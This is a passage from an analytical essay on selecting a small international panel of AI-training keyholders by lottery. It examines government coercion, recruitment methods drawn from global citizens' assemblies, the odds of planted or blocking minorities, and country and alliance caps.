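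It is hard to say how much of this would apply to people chosen by lottery. A judge might favour the home state because governments put forward candidates whose views they like, because the judge hopes for another term or a job at home, or because people who grow up in a country tend to see the world as their neighbours do. A lottery removes the first cause, and a single non-renewable term weakens the second. The third would remain, because a panel that resembles the population will share its outlook. The studies of the International Court of Justice cannot easily separate these causes, because all three apply to its judges. The European finding about careers suggests that incentives matter, which favours a lottery, but a keyholder who teaches in a state school or works for a state-owned company also has a career to worry about. Judges are also trained to set their loyalties aside and must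 give reasons for their rulings. A reasonable guess is that keyholders chosen by lottery would still favour their own countries, but less than the judges in The Hague do.

The question would come up whenever a company from a keyholder's country, or one of its foreign rivals, applied for approval. One response is to ask keyholders from the applicant's country to step aside. This makes approval harder, because if two of the fifteen withdraw and the threshold stays at ten, four refusals are enough to block the job instead of six. The International Court of Justice lets judges hear cases involving their own countries, and a state with no judge on the court can appoint one for the case. Letting states do this on a panel chosen by lottery would bring back government appointment.

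### When a keyholder has several home states

So far each keyholder has had one country, but many people have ties to two or three. What a government can do depends on the kind of tie:

| Keyholder's tie to a state | What that state can do alone | What it needs another state's help for |
|---|---|---|
| Lives there | Arrest, search, seize the signing device, order secrecy | Nothing |
| Is a citizen but lives abroad | Issue legal orders, refuse a passport, arrest on a visit | Arrest or search abroad |
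| Has relatives or property there | Question or detain relatives, freeze property | Arrest or search of the keyholder |

Meng was in the middle row while he lived in France and moved to the top row when he landed in China. A keyholder who lives abroad can avoid that by never going home, but that is a lot to ask of someone chosen by lottery. Some legal duties, such as the one in China's intelligence law, apply to every citizen, but China would find it harder to enforce that duty against someone in Lyon.

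Suppose a nurse in Toronto has Canadian and Iranian passports and her parents live in Tehran. Only Canada could search her home, but Iran could question her parents. If she visited them, Iran would treat her as only Iranian and might refuse to let Canadian diplomats see her. Section 22 would not help her parents, because it protects experts but not their families. Mazilu's complaint about pressure on his family suggests how much this gap could matter.

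Counting only where keyholders live would understate a government's influence over the panel. Suppose two of the fifteen keyholders live in one country, a third is its citizen but lives abroad, a fourth has its passport as a second nationality, and a fifth has parents there. Only two are residents, but the government has some hold over five, one short of the six it needs to block a job. Organisers could limit how many keyholders any one state has some hold over, but they would then have to ask candidates about their relatives, and the limit would affect migrants and their children most. Banning dual nationals would be simpler but would exclude millions of people for a nationality they may have acquired at birth.

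### From one complete reach to many partial ones

Mixing nationalities makes it more likely that some keyholder comes under pressure, because more governments can apply it. If each of fifteen governments had a 2% chance of coercing its own citizen on the panel, and they acted independently, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one did so. But if a national panel also had a 2% risk of capture, its government would get all fifteen signatures when capture happened. A government that coerces its citizen on the mixed panel gets one signature, and must either find nine more among people it cannot arrest or persuade other governments to help. To stop a job, it needs only five more refusals, which a few governments acting together could supply.

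Secrecy is also harder to keep. A British order can forbid a British keyholder to speak, but it does not bind a colleague in Brazil who notices that the British member has stopped answering questions or suddenly changed sides. In the final report, Mazilu thanks six members of the sub-commission by name for helping him write it during his years of detention. They were foreigners, so Romania could not detain them. Although they could not free him, they kept him in post, kept asking where he was and helped take the case to the court.

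## How can people be drawn at random when there is no world register?

A national lottery usually starts with a list. Courts pick jurors from the electoral roll, and a government that keeps a population register can draw names from it. No such list covers the whole world. Some countries have no complete register, and others would probably refuse to hand theirs to a foreign panel.

Without a world register, organisers have drawn places first and then looked for people there. In this location lottery, a computer picks points on the map, with more populous places more likely to be picked. Two global citizens' assemblies chose their members this way, in 2021 and 2026, and the European Union now uses a similar method for its citizens' panels. All of these bodies were purely advisory.

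### One hundred points on a map

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis brought together 100 people from around the world in late 2021 for 68 hours of online meetings on how humanity could deal with climate change fairly and effectively. The Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes how they were selected. On 24 June 2021, the organisers drew 100 points on the globe using a NASA database of population density, which estimates how many people live in each small area of land. The computer is ten times as likely to pick an area with 50,000 residents as one with 5,000, which evens out the chances of the people in them.

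In their evaluation of the assembly, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) note that the program capped the number of points so that populous countries would not be overrepresented. The cap can't have made much difference, because China and India each received 18 points, almost exactly their share of the world's population. Points fell in 49 countries and territories, but by chance none fell in Haiti or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change. The organisers put the code online and streamed the draw live.

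Next, the organisers looked for a Community Host near each point. A Community Host is a local organisation that finds candidates and supports the one selected. It might be a library, a sports club, a faith group or a community centre. The organisers advertised for hosts, asked their professional contacts and approached likely organisations they had no previous contact with.

Each host then had to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres of its point. A circle of that radius covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England, so the region was fixed but the host could choose almost everything else. One point fell in Singapore, where the circle also covers parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. A keyholder lottery would need a rule about whether recruiters may cross a border, because the draw is meant to spread the keyholders across governments.

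The Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* told hosts to recruit in the street or by knocking on doors. The organisers preferred these methods because they could reach people without a mobile phone or a formal address. Hosts were supposed to find equal numbers of men and women with a range of ages and incomes, and to include four people who considered climate change an emergency and two who did not.

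Together the hosts produced a pool of 675 people. That averages nearly seven per point, so some hosts must have recruited more than the recommended six. A second lottery, run with free software called Stratify Select, then took one candidate from each point so that the whole group resembled the world's population. It came close on most of the traits the organisers had chosen:

| Trait | Target | Members selected |
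|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| Aged 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never attended school, or left before age 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school at 20 or later | 16.0% | 21% |
| Did not consider climate change a global crisis | 33.1% | 32% |

Under the same targets, about five of fifteen keyholders would have little or no schooling. They might judge a company's honesty as well as anyone, but someone would have to explain the safety file to them, and that person would have a lot of influence over their votes.

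Matching the population on paper did not guarantee a matching range of opinions. A third of the members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found that climate denial did not feature in the discussions. Arguments that capitalism was the problem were also largely absent. The evaluators think the choice of expert evidence may have narrowed the debate. Recruitment may have contributed too, since some hosts said they had trouble finding people who did not believe in climate change. A host who could not find enough sceptics could fill the quota with anyone willing to give the required answer to one question.

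### When the host already knew the candidate

The recruitment rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a member, so hosts were not supposed to choose people they knew, but some did. Members told the evaluators that they had met their host on a language course or worked with them in a civil society organisation, and some described their host as a friend.

The hosts had understandable reasons. They were short of time, and many could not knock on doors because of Covid-19 lockdowns. Others had to recruit in thinly populated areas or in places with poor internet access or violent conflict. Some hosts were based far from the point they were supposed to serve. Several invited the relatives of friends or acquaintances. A host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street: "Maybe in Europe you can do it, but here, no."

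Hosts in authoritarian countries found it difficult to approach random people about an online political event. A keyholder lottery would be much harder to run there. A government that licenses civil society organisations can decide which ones may act as hosts, and residents may reasonably suspect that a stranger offering them a vote on foreign AI projects is a spy or a police informer.

Curato and colleagues say the friendships could be seen as unfair, because they gave an advantage to people who already had connections to campaign groups and charities. They say the rule could also be seen as partly at fault, since in a tight-knit community everyone knows everyone and no recruiter could find a stranger. Both views are reasonable for an assembly that gives advice. For keyholders, a bigger worry than unfairness is that a friend of the host may also take instructions from the host.

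The evaluation drew on 48 interviews with members, hosts, facilitators, organisers and advisers. The interviews cannot show how common these friendships were across the assembly, because the evaluators deliberately concentrated on members from disadvantaged backgrounds. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her research centre was a founding partner. If anything, these ties make the criticism more believable, because she had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

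### What changed in 2026

The second assembly, on food and climate, had 105 members from about 60 countries and territories. They met online for 42 hours between 17 January and 14 March 2026. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the organisers again based the location lottery on NASA population data, but this time set maximum numbers for UN regions as well as for countries, required at least 60 countries and gave slightly more places to the countries most vulnerable to climate change. These changes widened the spread of countries but made individuals' chances somewhat less equal.

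The organisers drew the points in September 2025. Regional teams spent the rest of the year looking for hosts, each of which had to find five to ten candidates. In early January an algorithm chose one person from each point, again balancing the group by gender, age, education and other traits.

A larger pool gives the software more room to meet its quotas, but it does not make the host's choices more random. The regional teams could also influence the result. *Global Citizen's Assembly* (Corganisers, 2026) describes how Corganisers, as Regional Lead for North America and the United Kingdom, recruited the hosts, who then recruited the members. Anyone who wanted to plant a member could therefore try to influence the regional team's choice of host before any candidate had come forward.

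Hosts may not always have relied on chance encounters. Anna Mbabzi, who runs a farm with about twenty seasonal workers and sells milk through a local cooperative, recalls a phone call inviting her to apply (Global Citizens' Assembly, *The Ugandan dairy farmer helping to reshape global climate decisions*). Another member, Abraham Jayariyu, is a leader of the Wayúu people in Colombia (Global Citizens' Assembly, *Global assemblies*). Both sound like people a local organisation might already know. But organisers tend to publicise members with interesting lives, so we can infer very little about the other 103 from two profiles.

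The organisers have published a report on the 2026 assembly's methods and results. No independent evaluation seems to have appeared yet, so nobody outside the project has shown whether the hosts had fewer ties to candidates than in 2021. An evaluator could find out fairly cheaply by asking every candidate in the pool, including those who lost the second lottery, how they met their recruiter.

### Random phone calls in Europe

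The European Union tried a different method in 2021 for the four citizens' panels of the Conference on the Future of Europe, a large public consultation. That April, Agence Europe reported that each panel would have 200 members, a third of them under 25, with at least one man and one woman from every member state.

The polling company Kantar recruited the panel members through a network of national agencies, according to *Study on the Citizens' Panels* (Jones, Migliavacca and colleagues, 2022), an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis. In 19 of the 27 countries, the agencies relied on calls to randomly generated telephone numbers. Finland's agency drew from a national register, while those in Ireland and Slovenia recruited face to face. The caller asked about age, occupation, education and so on, and offered the person a place at once if the panel still needed someone with that profile.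 Kantar did not first gather a pool of candidates and then hold a second lottery among them, though it did build up a reserve list of 200.

Random dialling takes away most of the recruiter's discretion, because a caller who does not know whose telephone will ring can hardly favour a friend. But most people decline. Acceptance rates ranged from 0.7% to 30% across countries, with a median of 5%. At 5%, an agency needs about 20 conversations to find one panellist, and at 0.7% more than 140. Malta and Ireland had the two highest rates. Kantar blamed low trust for its problems in Poland and the Czech Republic, and the evaluators add that there had been little media coverage to prepare people for the call.

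The panels were smaller than planned. Instead of 800 people, 704 took part in the first round of sessions and 675 in the third. One panel had only about a third of its intended Polish members at first. Kantar also struggled to find people with little education. On the fourth panel, 57% of members had a degree, compared with 28% of the EU's population.

The people who agreed to come also seem to have liked the EU more than those who did not. In a survey, 67% of the panellists who replied had a positive image of the EU, compared with 45% of the public, and 44% agreed completely that more decisions should be taken at EU level, compared with about 20% of the public. These gaps probably exaggerate the difference in who joined, because only 61% of panellists answered, and they did so after a first weekend at the European Parliament in Strasbourg. But recruiters had set no quotas for attitudes to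 the EU, so nothing corrected for enthusiasm. A keyholder panel might attract people who are excited about AI or people who are terrified of it, and its organisers would have trouble telling which had happened.

The EU deliberately gave some people a higher chance of selection than others. Small countries got more seats than their populations would justify, so that their citizens had a voice. Someone in Malta had 16 chances in a million of being selected, while someone in Germany, France, Italy or Spain had fewer than 1.5. People aged 16 to 25 had more than three times the chance of older people. The organisers could at least state these differences openly, because they had chosen them in advance.

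### From the telephone to the front door

Later European panels have about 150 members. According to the European Commission's *People-powered Politics*, young people still fill a third of the places, but the number from each country now depends on its population. A small country may send too few people to cover every age group and occupation, so the organisers spread those categories over several panels.

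Recruiters for the two panels held in 2026 went door to door. The first panel met between March and May to discuss how Europeans could prepare for crises. According to *EU seeks citizens' support for preparedness*, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs civic lotteries, and its local partners visited 150 randomly selected locations across the EU. Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* reports that they did the same between 22 May and 7 June for an autumn panel on democracy. Interested residents joined a pool, and a second lottery picked the members. The EU's method is now closer to that of the global assemblies, although the EU sends recruiters to front doors instead of letting a host choose whom to ask.

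The choice of local partner still matters. In Malta, the recruiter for the panel on crises was Repubblika, a civil society group that campaigns for the rule of law. It told residents that every citizen had an equal chance of a visit. There is no reason to think it chose people for their opinions, but a campaign group has political opponents, who could easily attack the selection if a Maltese keyholder ever voted against the government's wishes. A recruiter with close ties to the government would be open to the same attack from the government's critics.

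Organisers can make the last part of the search random without much money or technology. Democratic Odyssey, a transnational assembly that met in Athens, asked its partners to choose addresses by lottery. Sortition Europe's *Democratic Lottery Report* says they rolled dice, drew lots and threw darts at a map. Darts are a poor choice because they favour large empty areas and depend on the thrower's aim. Dice work well if the partner numbers the streets and houses beforehand and someone else watches the roll.

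### The chance of being chosen

A person's chance of a seat is the product of four separate chances:

*P* = *L* × *A* × *C* × *D*

- *L* is the chance that the location lottery puts a point near enough to the person's home.
- *A* is the chance that the recruiter then approaches this person.
- *C* is the chance that the person consents to be a candidate.
- *D* is the chance that the second lottery draws this person from the pool.

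In an ideal draw, these probabilities would give everyone roughly the same chance. Suppose the world has 7.9 billion people, about the population in 2021, and a woman has 10 million people living within 200 kilometres of her. The chance that one of 100 points lands within that distance is roughly 100 × 10 million ÷ 7.9 billion, or about one in eight. Suppose the host then approaches six residents at random, all six agree, and the second lottery treats them equally. *A* is then six in 10 million, *C* is one and *D* is one in six. Multiplying these by the one-in-eight chance gives her a chance of about one in 79 million, which equals 100 seats divided by 7.9 billion people.

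Someone with one million people living around her is ten times less likely to have a lottery point land nearby than someone with ten million. But once a point does land nearby, the host is ten times more likely to approach her, so her overall chance is the same. A location lottery can therefore be fair to both city dwellers and villagers without a register.

The calculation fails when hosts pick the candidates. Suppose a host recruits all six from 300 acquaintances. Once a point has landed nearby, each acquaintance has a 1 in 300 chance of getting the seat, about 33,000 times the 1 in 10 million chance they would have in a fair search. Strangers in the region have no chance. Nobody could detect this from the published code or the video of the draw.

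Only *L* is known when the host begins, and its accuracy depends on the population data, which are least reliable in countries that have not held a census for decades. *A* depends on whom the host knows, where the host is willing to walk and who looks approachable. In the European panels, *C* was about forty times higher in the most willing country than in the least willing.

*D* can be estimated later by running the selection software thousands of times on the finished pool and counting how often each person wins. It varies from person to person because the quotas favour candidates with scarce traits. If few hosts have found elderly people with little schooling, the few in the pool become much more likely to win. A dishonest host who learned which profiles were scarce could exploit this by recruiting an obedient candidate who fitted one, or by lying about a candidate's age or education.

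Jones and colleagues cite guidance that the initial sample is usually at least 100 times as large as the final panel. The 2021 assembly had fewer than seven candidates for each seat, and the 2026 assembly asked for between five and ten. Fifteen keyholders would need 1,500 candidates to reach the usual ratio, or 100 at each point, which is more than most hosts could find among their friends.

### Why one host matters more with fifteen seats

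In the two global assemblies, every point produced exactly one member, so a host who filled a pool with loyal friends could guarantee one of them the seat, whoever was drawn in the second lottery. The damage is limited in an assembly of 100 members who only give advice, because six planted members would shift a vote by about six percentage points. On the panel of fifteen, six planted keyholders could block every training run that needed the panel's approval, and ten could approve any run they liked.

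Planting someone is also safer for the host than coercing a sitting keyholder, because a threat or a bribe leaves a witness who may go to the press. If the host selects people who already share its wishes, it doesn't have to threaten anyone, and the keyholders may not know why they were approached.

The host does not need to fill the whole pool. Suppose that somebody manages to place friendly candidates in all fifteen pools, each of which has six people, and that the second lottery gives everyone in a pool the same chance. The number of friendly keyholders then follows the same arithmetic as fifteen tosses of a weighted coin:

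| Friendly candidates in each pool of six | Chance of at least six friendly keyholders | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | about 1 in 46,000 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 85% | 15% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

So one planted candidate per pool would achieve little, but three would usually be enough to obstruct the panel. Few outsiders could reach all fifteen pools. The central organisers and the regional teams that recruit the hosts are best placed to do so. About 59% of the world's population lives in Asia, so a single team covering the whole continent would choose the hosts for around nine of fifteen points in a draw weighted by population.

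A host's influence also continues after the lottery. Under the 2021 terms, each host received a $3,500 grant and paid the member $700 of it. The host also supplied a computer and internet connection if the member needed them, and a companion who translated and helped the member follow the sessions. Many members could not have taken part without this help, but the same arrangement would be dangerous for a keyholder. Whoever supplies the computer could alter the file on the screen, and the keyholder would then sign for a job that differed from its description. A keyholder might also hesitate to disagree with the host who pays them.

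### Giving the host less to decide

The simplest precaution is to have one organisation find the candidates and another, with no connection to it, look after the person selected. The panel could pay keyholders directly and issue their equipment itself. Someone who corrupted the recruiter would then have no continuing hold over the keyholder, apart from any loyalty that existed from the start.

Two recruiters could also work separately at each point and supply half the pool each. If one of them were corrupt, there would still be an even chance that the seat went to an honest candidate. Where it is safe to knock on doors, a computer could choose the addresses and an observer could accompany the recruiter. An auditor could telephone a random sample of candidates and ask how they met the recruiter, as polling companies do to catch interviewers who invent their interviews.

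Drawing far more points than seats would probably help most. Suppose the organisers drew 150 points, recruited a pool at each, and only then picked 15 of them to provide a keyholder each. A corrupt host would have a one-in-ten chance of placing anyone on the panel. To get six friendly keyholders on average, an outsider would have to corrupt about 60 hosts instead of six, and with that many people involved, someone would probably reveal the scheme. The drawback is that organisers would have to recruit at ten times as many places, and the work of nine in ten hosts would go unused.

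Fixed regions could replace drawn points. WCA's *Our Model*, a draft plan for a world assembly, divides the globe into 171 regions of about 38 to 40 million people and recruits one person from each. Some regions contain several countries and others only part of one. Fixed regions guarantee a good spread, which a small draw might miss. But everyone would know years ahead where the seats were, and each region would still need a recruiter, so it would be easier to plant someone unless the plan also included a random draw within each region.

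The location lottery also has a timing weakness. In 2021, eleven weeks passed between the public draw of the points and the deadline for finding candidates. In 2026 the gap was more than three months. During that time, anyone who wanted to influence a host could have used the list of locations to look for one. Keeping the points secret until recruitment ends would remove this opportunity, but it would also make it easier for the organisers to replace an inconvenient point. As a compromise, the organisers could keep the list secret but publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it on the day of the draw. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a location. After recruitment they would publish the list, and outsiders could check it against the fingerprint.

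Outsiders would also need to know that the organisers had run the draw only once. Even if the software works correctly, someone could run it fifty times and keep the result they like best. A common solution is to announce beforehand that the program will start from a number nobody can control, such as the results of next Saturday's national lotteries in several countries.

None of these precautions helps much where the state watches every organisation that might recruit people and every home a recruiter might visit. The founders of a panel would have to either leave such a country out of the draw, excluding perhaps hundreds of millions of people, or include it and assume that its government influenced who was chosen.

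## How many keyholders could one government or alliance reach?

An honest draw can still put several keyholders under one government. The 2021 assembly shows how seats tend to be distributed. China and India each received 18 of its 100 points, the United States five and Indonesia four. Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria had three each, and Bangladesh, Russia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of Congo had two each. The other 38 countries and territories in Curato and colleagues' table had one each.

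If the lottery were scaled down to fifteen keyholders, China and India would average 2.7 seats each, and no other country would average even one. The United States would average 0.64, based on its share of the world's population, and about half of all draws would include nobody from there. A single draw can differ widely from these averages.

### Luck in a small draw

If a country has a share *p* of the world's people, and the location lottery places each of the fifteen points independently, the chance that exactly *j* of them fall in that country is

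*P*(*j*) = C(15, *j*) × *p*<sup>*j*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>15 − *j*</sup>

Here C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* seats out of fifteen. For a country with 18% of the world's people, the chance of exactly six seats is 5,005 × 0.18<sup>6</sup> × 0.82<sup>9</sup>, or 2.9%. Adding the chances of seven or more seats brings the total to 3.9%. A country of that size would hold a blocking minority in about one draw in 26, and the ten seats needed to authorise a job in about four draws in 100,000.

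China and India are both about that size, so the chance that one or the other could block alone is nearly 8%. Together they have 36% of the world's people, and their governments could block in 47% of draws if they worked together.

A higher threshold again trades forced approvals for obstruction:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | 18% bloc can authorise | 18% bloc can block | 36% bloc can authorise | 36% bloc can block |
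|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.004% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 47% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.00003% | 28% | 0.06% | 85% |

No threshold does well in every column. Founders who mainly fear a reckless training run would choose twelve and accept obstruction, while those who mainly fear obstruction would choose eight. Ten is a compromise that leans towards caution.

The table counts seats, but a government may not control every citizen who holds one. If, as before, keyholders under pressure gave in only half the time, a country with 18% of the population would have the same chance of blocking as one with 9%. Its chance would fall from 3.9% to about 0.13%. This is an advantage over a national panel, where the government can reach all fifteen keyholders and can still succeed if several refuse.

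A larger panel would also reduce the role of luck. In an assembly of 100, a country with 18% of the population would get 40 seats less than once in four million draws. That is the same proportion as six seats out of fifteen. With 45 keyholders and a threshold of 30, the country would get the 16 seats needed to block in about 0.4% of draws. But China and India together could block nearly 60% of the time, up from 47% with fifteen keyholders. A larger panel brings each bloc's share of seats closer to its share of the population, so it only helps against blocs too small to block without luck.

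### Equal people or equal countries

Organisers can remove most of the luck from how many seats each country gets while giving everyone the same chance of selection. They could use systematic sampling, which lines up the world's people by country and divides the line into fifteen equal stretches of about 550 million. A computer picks one random position and selects the person at that position in every stretch. China fills about 2.7 stretches, so it always gets two or three seats. Organisers could apply the method to points on a population map as easily as to names.

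It addresses the risk that one country gets enough seats to block by chance, but not the risk that two countries do so together. If China and India each get three seats, they have the six they need to block. With the two countries next to each other in the line, that would happen in about 40% of draws.

The organisers could go further by capping each country at two keyholders and skipping any later point that landed in a full country. They would have to set this rule before the draw, so that they never have a reason to run it twice. With two seats each, China and India together would be two short of a blocking minority. If the cap were one seat per country, it would take at least six governments to block and at least ten to approve.

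| Rule | Fewest governments that could block | Fewest that could approve | Chance of selection in China, compared with an equal draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple draw | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Systematic draw | 2 | 6 | 100% |
| At most two per country | 3 | 5 | at most 73% |
| One per country | 6 | 10 | at most 37% |

People who favour equal chances object to the last two rows. At the launch of a proposal for citizens' assemblies at the UN, the Oxford researcher Farsan Ghassim warned that any departure from randomness reduces legitimacy, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Global Citizens’ Assemblies should help revive the UN*. He asked, "If we over-represent certain groups, who decides which ones?" and said that such choices let elites take control. A resident of Chengdu could fairly object to having a third of the chance of selection that someone in Chile has.

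Campaigners for an elected UN assembly describe the opposite case. According to the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly's *To what extent would populous countries like India and China be able*, seats in direct proportion to population would give China about 20% and India 17%, while the 128 least populous states would share about 8%. The campaign considers this unacceptable because it would marginalise most countries. On a panel of fifteen, those 128 states would share a little over one seat.

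The campaign prefers degressive proportionality, under which bigger countries get more seats but fewer per person. Its *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* puts China's share under such schemes at 3% to 10% and India's at 2.8% to 9%. One common version weights countries by the square root of their population, so China, with about 260 times Singapore's population, would have about 16 times its weight. In a panel of fifteen, China's 3% to 10% would be about half a seat to one and a half seats, so the result would be close to one seat per country anyway.

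The campaign adds that delegates would vote individually, not as national blocs. This is less reassuring when applied to keyholders, because the concern is that a government could force its citizens to vote together.

Citizens' assemblies try to resemble the population, and fifteen people cannot do that for the world. *Global Citizens' Assemblies* (Bummel, Curato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that even 500 members would leave out very large minorities and that a proper sample would need more than 5,000. A keyholder panel would therefore be unrepresentative even without a cap, and adding one would make little difference. Ghassim's point about fairness still holds, since people can have an equal chance of joining an unrepresentative panel. But a keyholder's main job is to be hard to control, and people in populous countries would benefit from that as much as anyone. A cap of two seems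 justified despite making people's chances less equal, particularly as it applies to every country and nobody has to choose whom to favour.

The case for a limit of one is weaker. That limit protects against coalitions of three, four or five governments, which are harder to organise than a pair, and it reduces the chance of becoming a keyholder much more for people in China and India. A more extreme version would give every country the same chance whatever its size, making a resident of Singapore about 260 times as likely to be chosen as a resident of China.

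Even a simple cap requires somebody to decide what counts as a country. The 2021 table lists the Palestinian Territories separately, and researchers who rate the world's governments do the same for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Somaliland. The Chinese government would presumably insist that Taiwan is part of China, in which case a Taiwanese keyholder would use up one of China's places. WCA has drafted equal-population regions that avoid the question by ignoring borders, but they do not reduce a large state's influence, because China would fill about 36 of the 171.

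### Three in four people live in autocracies

The hardest objection to a global draw, which country limits do not answer, is that most of the people in it live under governments that could punish them for voting the wrong way. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates governments with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The autocracies contain 74% of the world's population, or about six billion people.

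About 28% of the world's people live in closed autocracies such as China, which hold no multiparty elections for their leaders. Another 46% live in electoral autocracies such as India and Pakistan, which hold such elections but fall short on free speech, free association or the fairness of the vote. By these ratings, 77 of the 100 points in the 2021 draw lie in countries and territories that are now autocracies of one kind or the other.

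With a share of 74%, citizens of autocracies would fill ten or more of the fifteen seats in about 83% of simple draws, and they would almost always have the six needed to block. Citizens of democracies would have enough seats to block in only about 17% of draws.

These figures depend heavily on how one classifies a few large countries:

| Share of people in autocracies | Where the figure comes from | Chance of ten or more seats |
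|---|---|---|
| 50% | V-Dem's estimate for 2005 | 15% |
| 56% | 2025, with India counted as a democracy | 29% |
| 70% | Illustrative | 72% |
| 74% | V-Dem's estimate for 2025 | 83% |

India alone moves the result from 83% to 29%. Nord and colleagues do not treat India as borderline, but they say Indonesia and Mexico, which they class as autocracies, could be democracies within the margin of error. Reclassifying those two would bring the share to roughly 70%. Nigeria and Kenya could move the other way, from democracy to autocracy.

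In a country with independent courts and newspapers, a keyholder who receives an illegal order can challenge it in court or take it to the press. Nord and colleagues find that media censorship has worsened substantially in 44 countries over the past decade and that 33 have become more willing to torture political opponents. A keyholder in such a country might reasonably sign whatever the police demand.

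Still, ten seats held by citizens of autocracies are not all under one government's control. The 77 points in the 2021 draw belong to 34 governments, some of them enemies. V-Dem rates both Russia and Ukraine as electoral autocracies, and they are at war with each other. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. To force an approval, several of these governments would have to want the same training run, agree to pressure their own keyholders and each succeed, without any of them telling the others' enemies. If they all applied pressure together and each keyholder had a 50% chance of giving in, they would get ten signatures in about 2% of draws.

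They would reach six refusals in about half of cases. Blocking is also easier to agree on, because governments with nothing else in common may all want to slow down an American company. So the objection is fairly weak if the concern is that autocracies would use the panel to authorise dangerous AI, and much stronger if the concern is that they would use it to obstruct.

Democracies can coerce people too, as the British order to Apple and the American threats against Anthropic show, and their ratings can fall quickly. Nord and colleagues write that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 for the first time in over 50 years, and that its legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third that year. It remains an electoral democracy. Democratic governments also already have another kind of control over AI compute, because the five places that dominate the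 supply of advanced chips are all democracies in V-Dem's ratings. A panel drawn only from democracies would put the keys and the chip factories under the same group of governments, and would exclude three quarters of humanity from the decision.

A milder remedy is to reserve six seats for citizens of democracies. No coalition of autocracies could then approve a job without persuading a keyholder from outside it. A person in a democracy would be about 1.9 times as likely to be chosen as a person in an autocracy. To stop autocracies from blocking jobs as well, the founders would have to limit their citizens to five seats, which would raise that ratio to 5.7.

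Even with country limits, citizens of autocracies would often hold ten or more seats. If China and India had two seats each and the other eleven went to the rest of the world by population, this would happen in about 74% of draws, because most people outside China and India also live in autocracies. Giving every country the same chance would cut the figure to about one draw in six, since autocracies only slightly outnumber democracies, but people in small states would then be hundreds of times more likely to serve than people in large ones.

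### Limits on alliances

Limits could instead be set by alliance, regardless of how the members are governed. In the 2021 draw, 13 points fell in member countries of NATO, the US-led defence alliance. Another 43 fell in six of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a political and security grouping that includes China, India, Russia, Pakistan and Iran. If a panel of fifteen were drawn with those shares, the NATO countries would have a blocking minority in fewer than 1% of draws, and the Shanghai group in 69%.

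Yet NATO is a much closer alliance than the Shanghai group. NATO's members have promised to defend one another, while the Shanghai group includes both India and Pakistan. A limit of five seats per organisation would hardly ever affect NATO, but it would make people in the Shanghai group's countries about a third less likely to be chosen than everyone else. India could reasonably complain that its citizens were losing seats because the limit wrongly treated India as an ally of China.

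The founders could count only treaties of mutual defence, which are public and fairly easy to identify, but governments that wanted more seats would then have a reason to keep their alliances informal. They could also group countries by how they vote in the UN General Assembly. That would leave less to the founders' judgement, but a government could easily change its votes if seats depended on them. A third option is to use the UN's existing regional groups. The Global Citizens' Assembly used limits on UN regions in its 2026 draw. However, countries in the same region aren't always allies, and the UN's Eastern European group includes both Russia and Ukraine.

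A different approach leaves the seats alone and changes which signatures count. Take three blocs with five keyholders each and a threshold of ten. Any two blocs could approve a job together without a single signature from the third. Requiring some signatures from every bloc prevents that, but also lets fewer people in one bloc stop everything:

| Signatures required from each bloc of five | Refusals within one bloc that block a job |
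|---|---|
| None | One bloc cannot block alone |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |

Requiring at least two approvals from each bloc seems tolerable. Two allied blocs would have to win over two keyholders in the third, and a single bloc could block a decision only if four of its five keyholders refused. Requiring three comes close to giving each bloc's leading government a veto.

Some governments would want a veto, and Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to bargain for one. The United States would need six of the fifteen seats for a veto, which is more than nine times its share of the world's population. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one collective approver, which would give them a stake in a system that the major powers otherwise dominate. They also see an argument against vetoes, because a large majority able to overrule any single state could prevent one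 country from becoming too powerful. They think states might accept such a rule if they were unsure whether they would be the one overruled. A lottery adds to that uncertainty, because no government knows before the draw whether it will have two citizens on the panel or none. But the United States and China already know that they have the most frontier AI to lose.

How many keyholders one alliance could reach depends largely on who defines the blocs. If the founding governments do it, each will try to group its rivals under one limit and spread its allies across several. An outside institute would be less self-interested, but governments would fight over its yearly ratings, and a changed rating could alter the balance of the panel mid-term. It is probably safer to rely on two rules that don't require sorting countries into blocs: no country may have more than two keyholders, and approval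 requires signatures from at least seven countries. Without the second rule, five governments with two keyholders each could meet a threshold of ten. The founders would still have to decide how to treat Taiwan under these rules.

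## Can keyholders without a common language decide together?

A panel with at most two keyholders from each country would be hard for any one government to control, but its members might speak eight different languages. They would have to understand a company's file, ask questions about it and sometimes persuade one another. Most would need an interpreter or a translated text to do any of this. Both global citizens' assemblies left translation largely to the Community Hosts, while the European Union provides professional interpreters for its citizens' panels.

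### English in the middle

Members of the 2021 Global Assembly spoke at least thirteen languages between them, and 64% needed a translator. The assembly used English as its exchange language. Experts gave evidence in English, and facilitators worked from an English script. Members who spoke no English could communicate with speakers of other languages only through translation into English.

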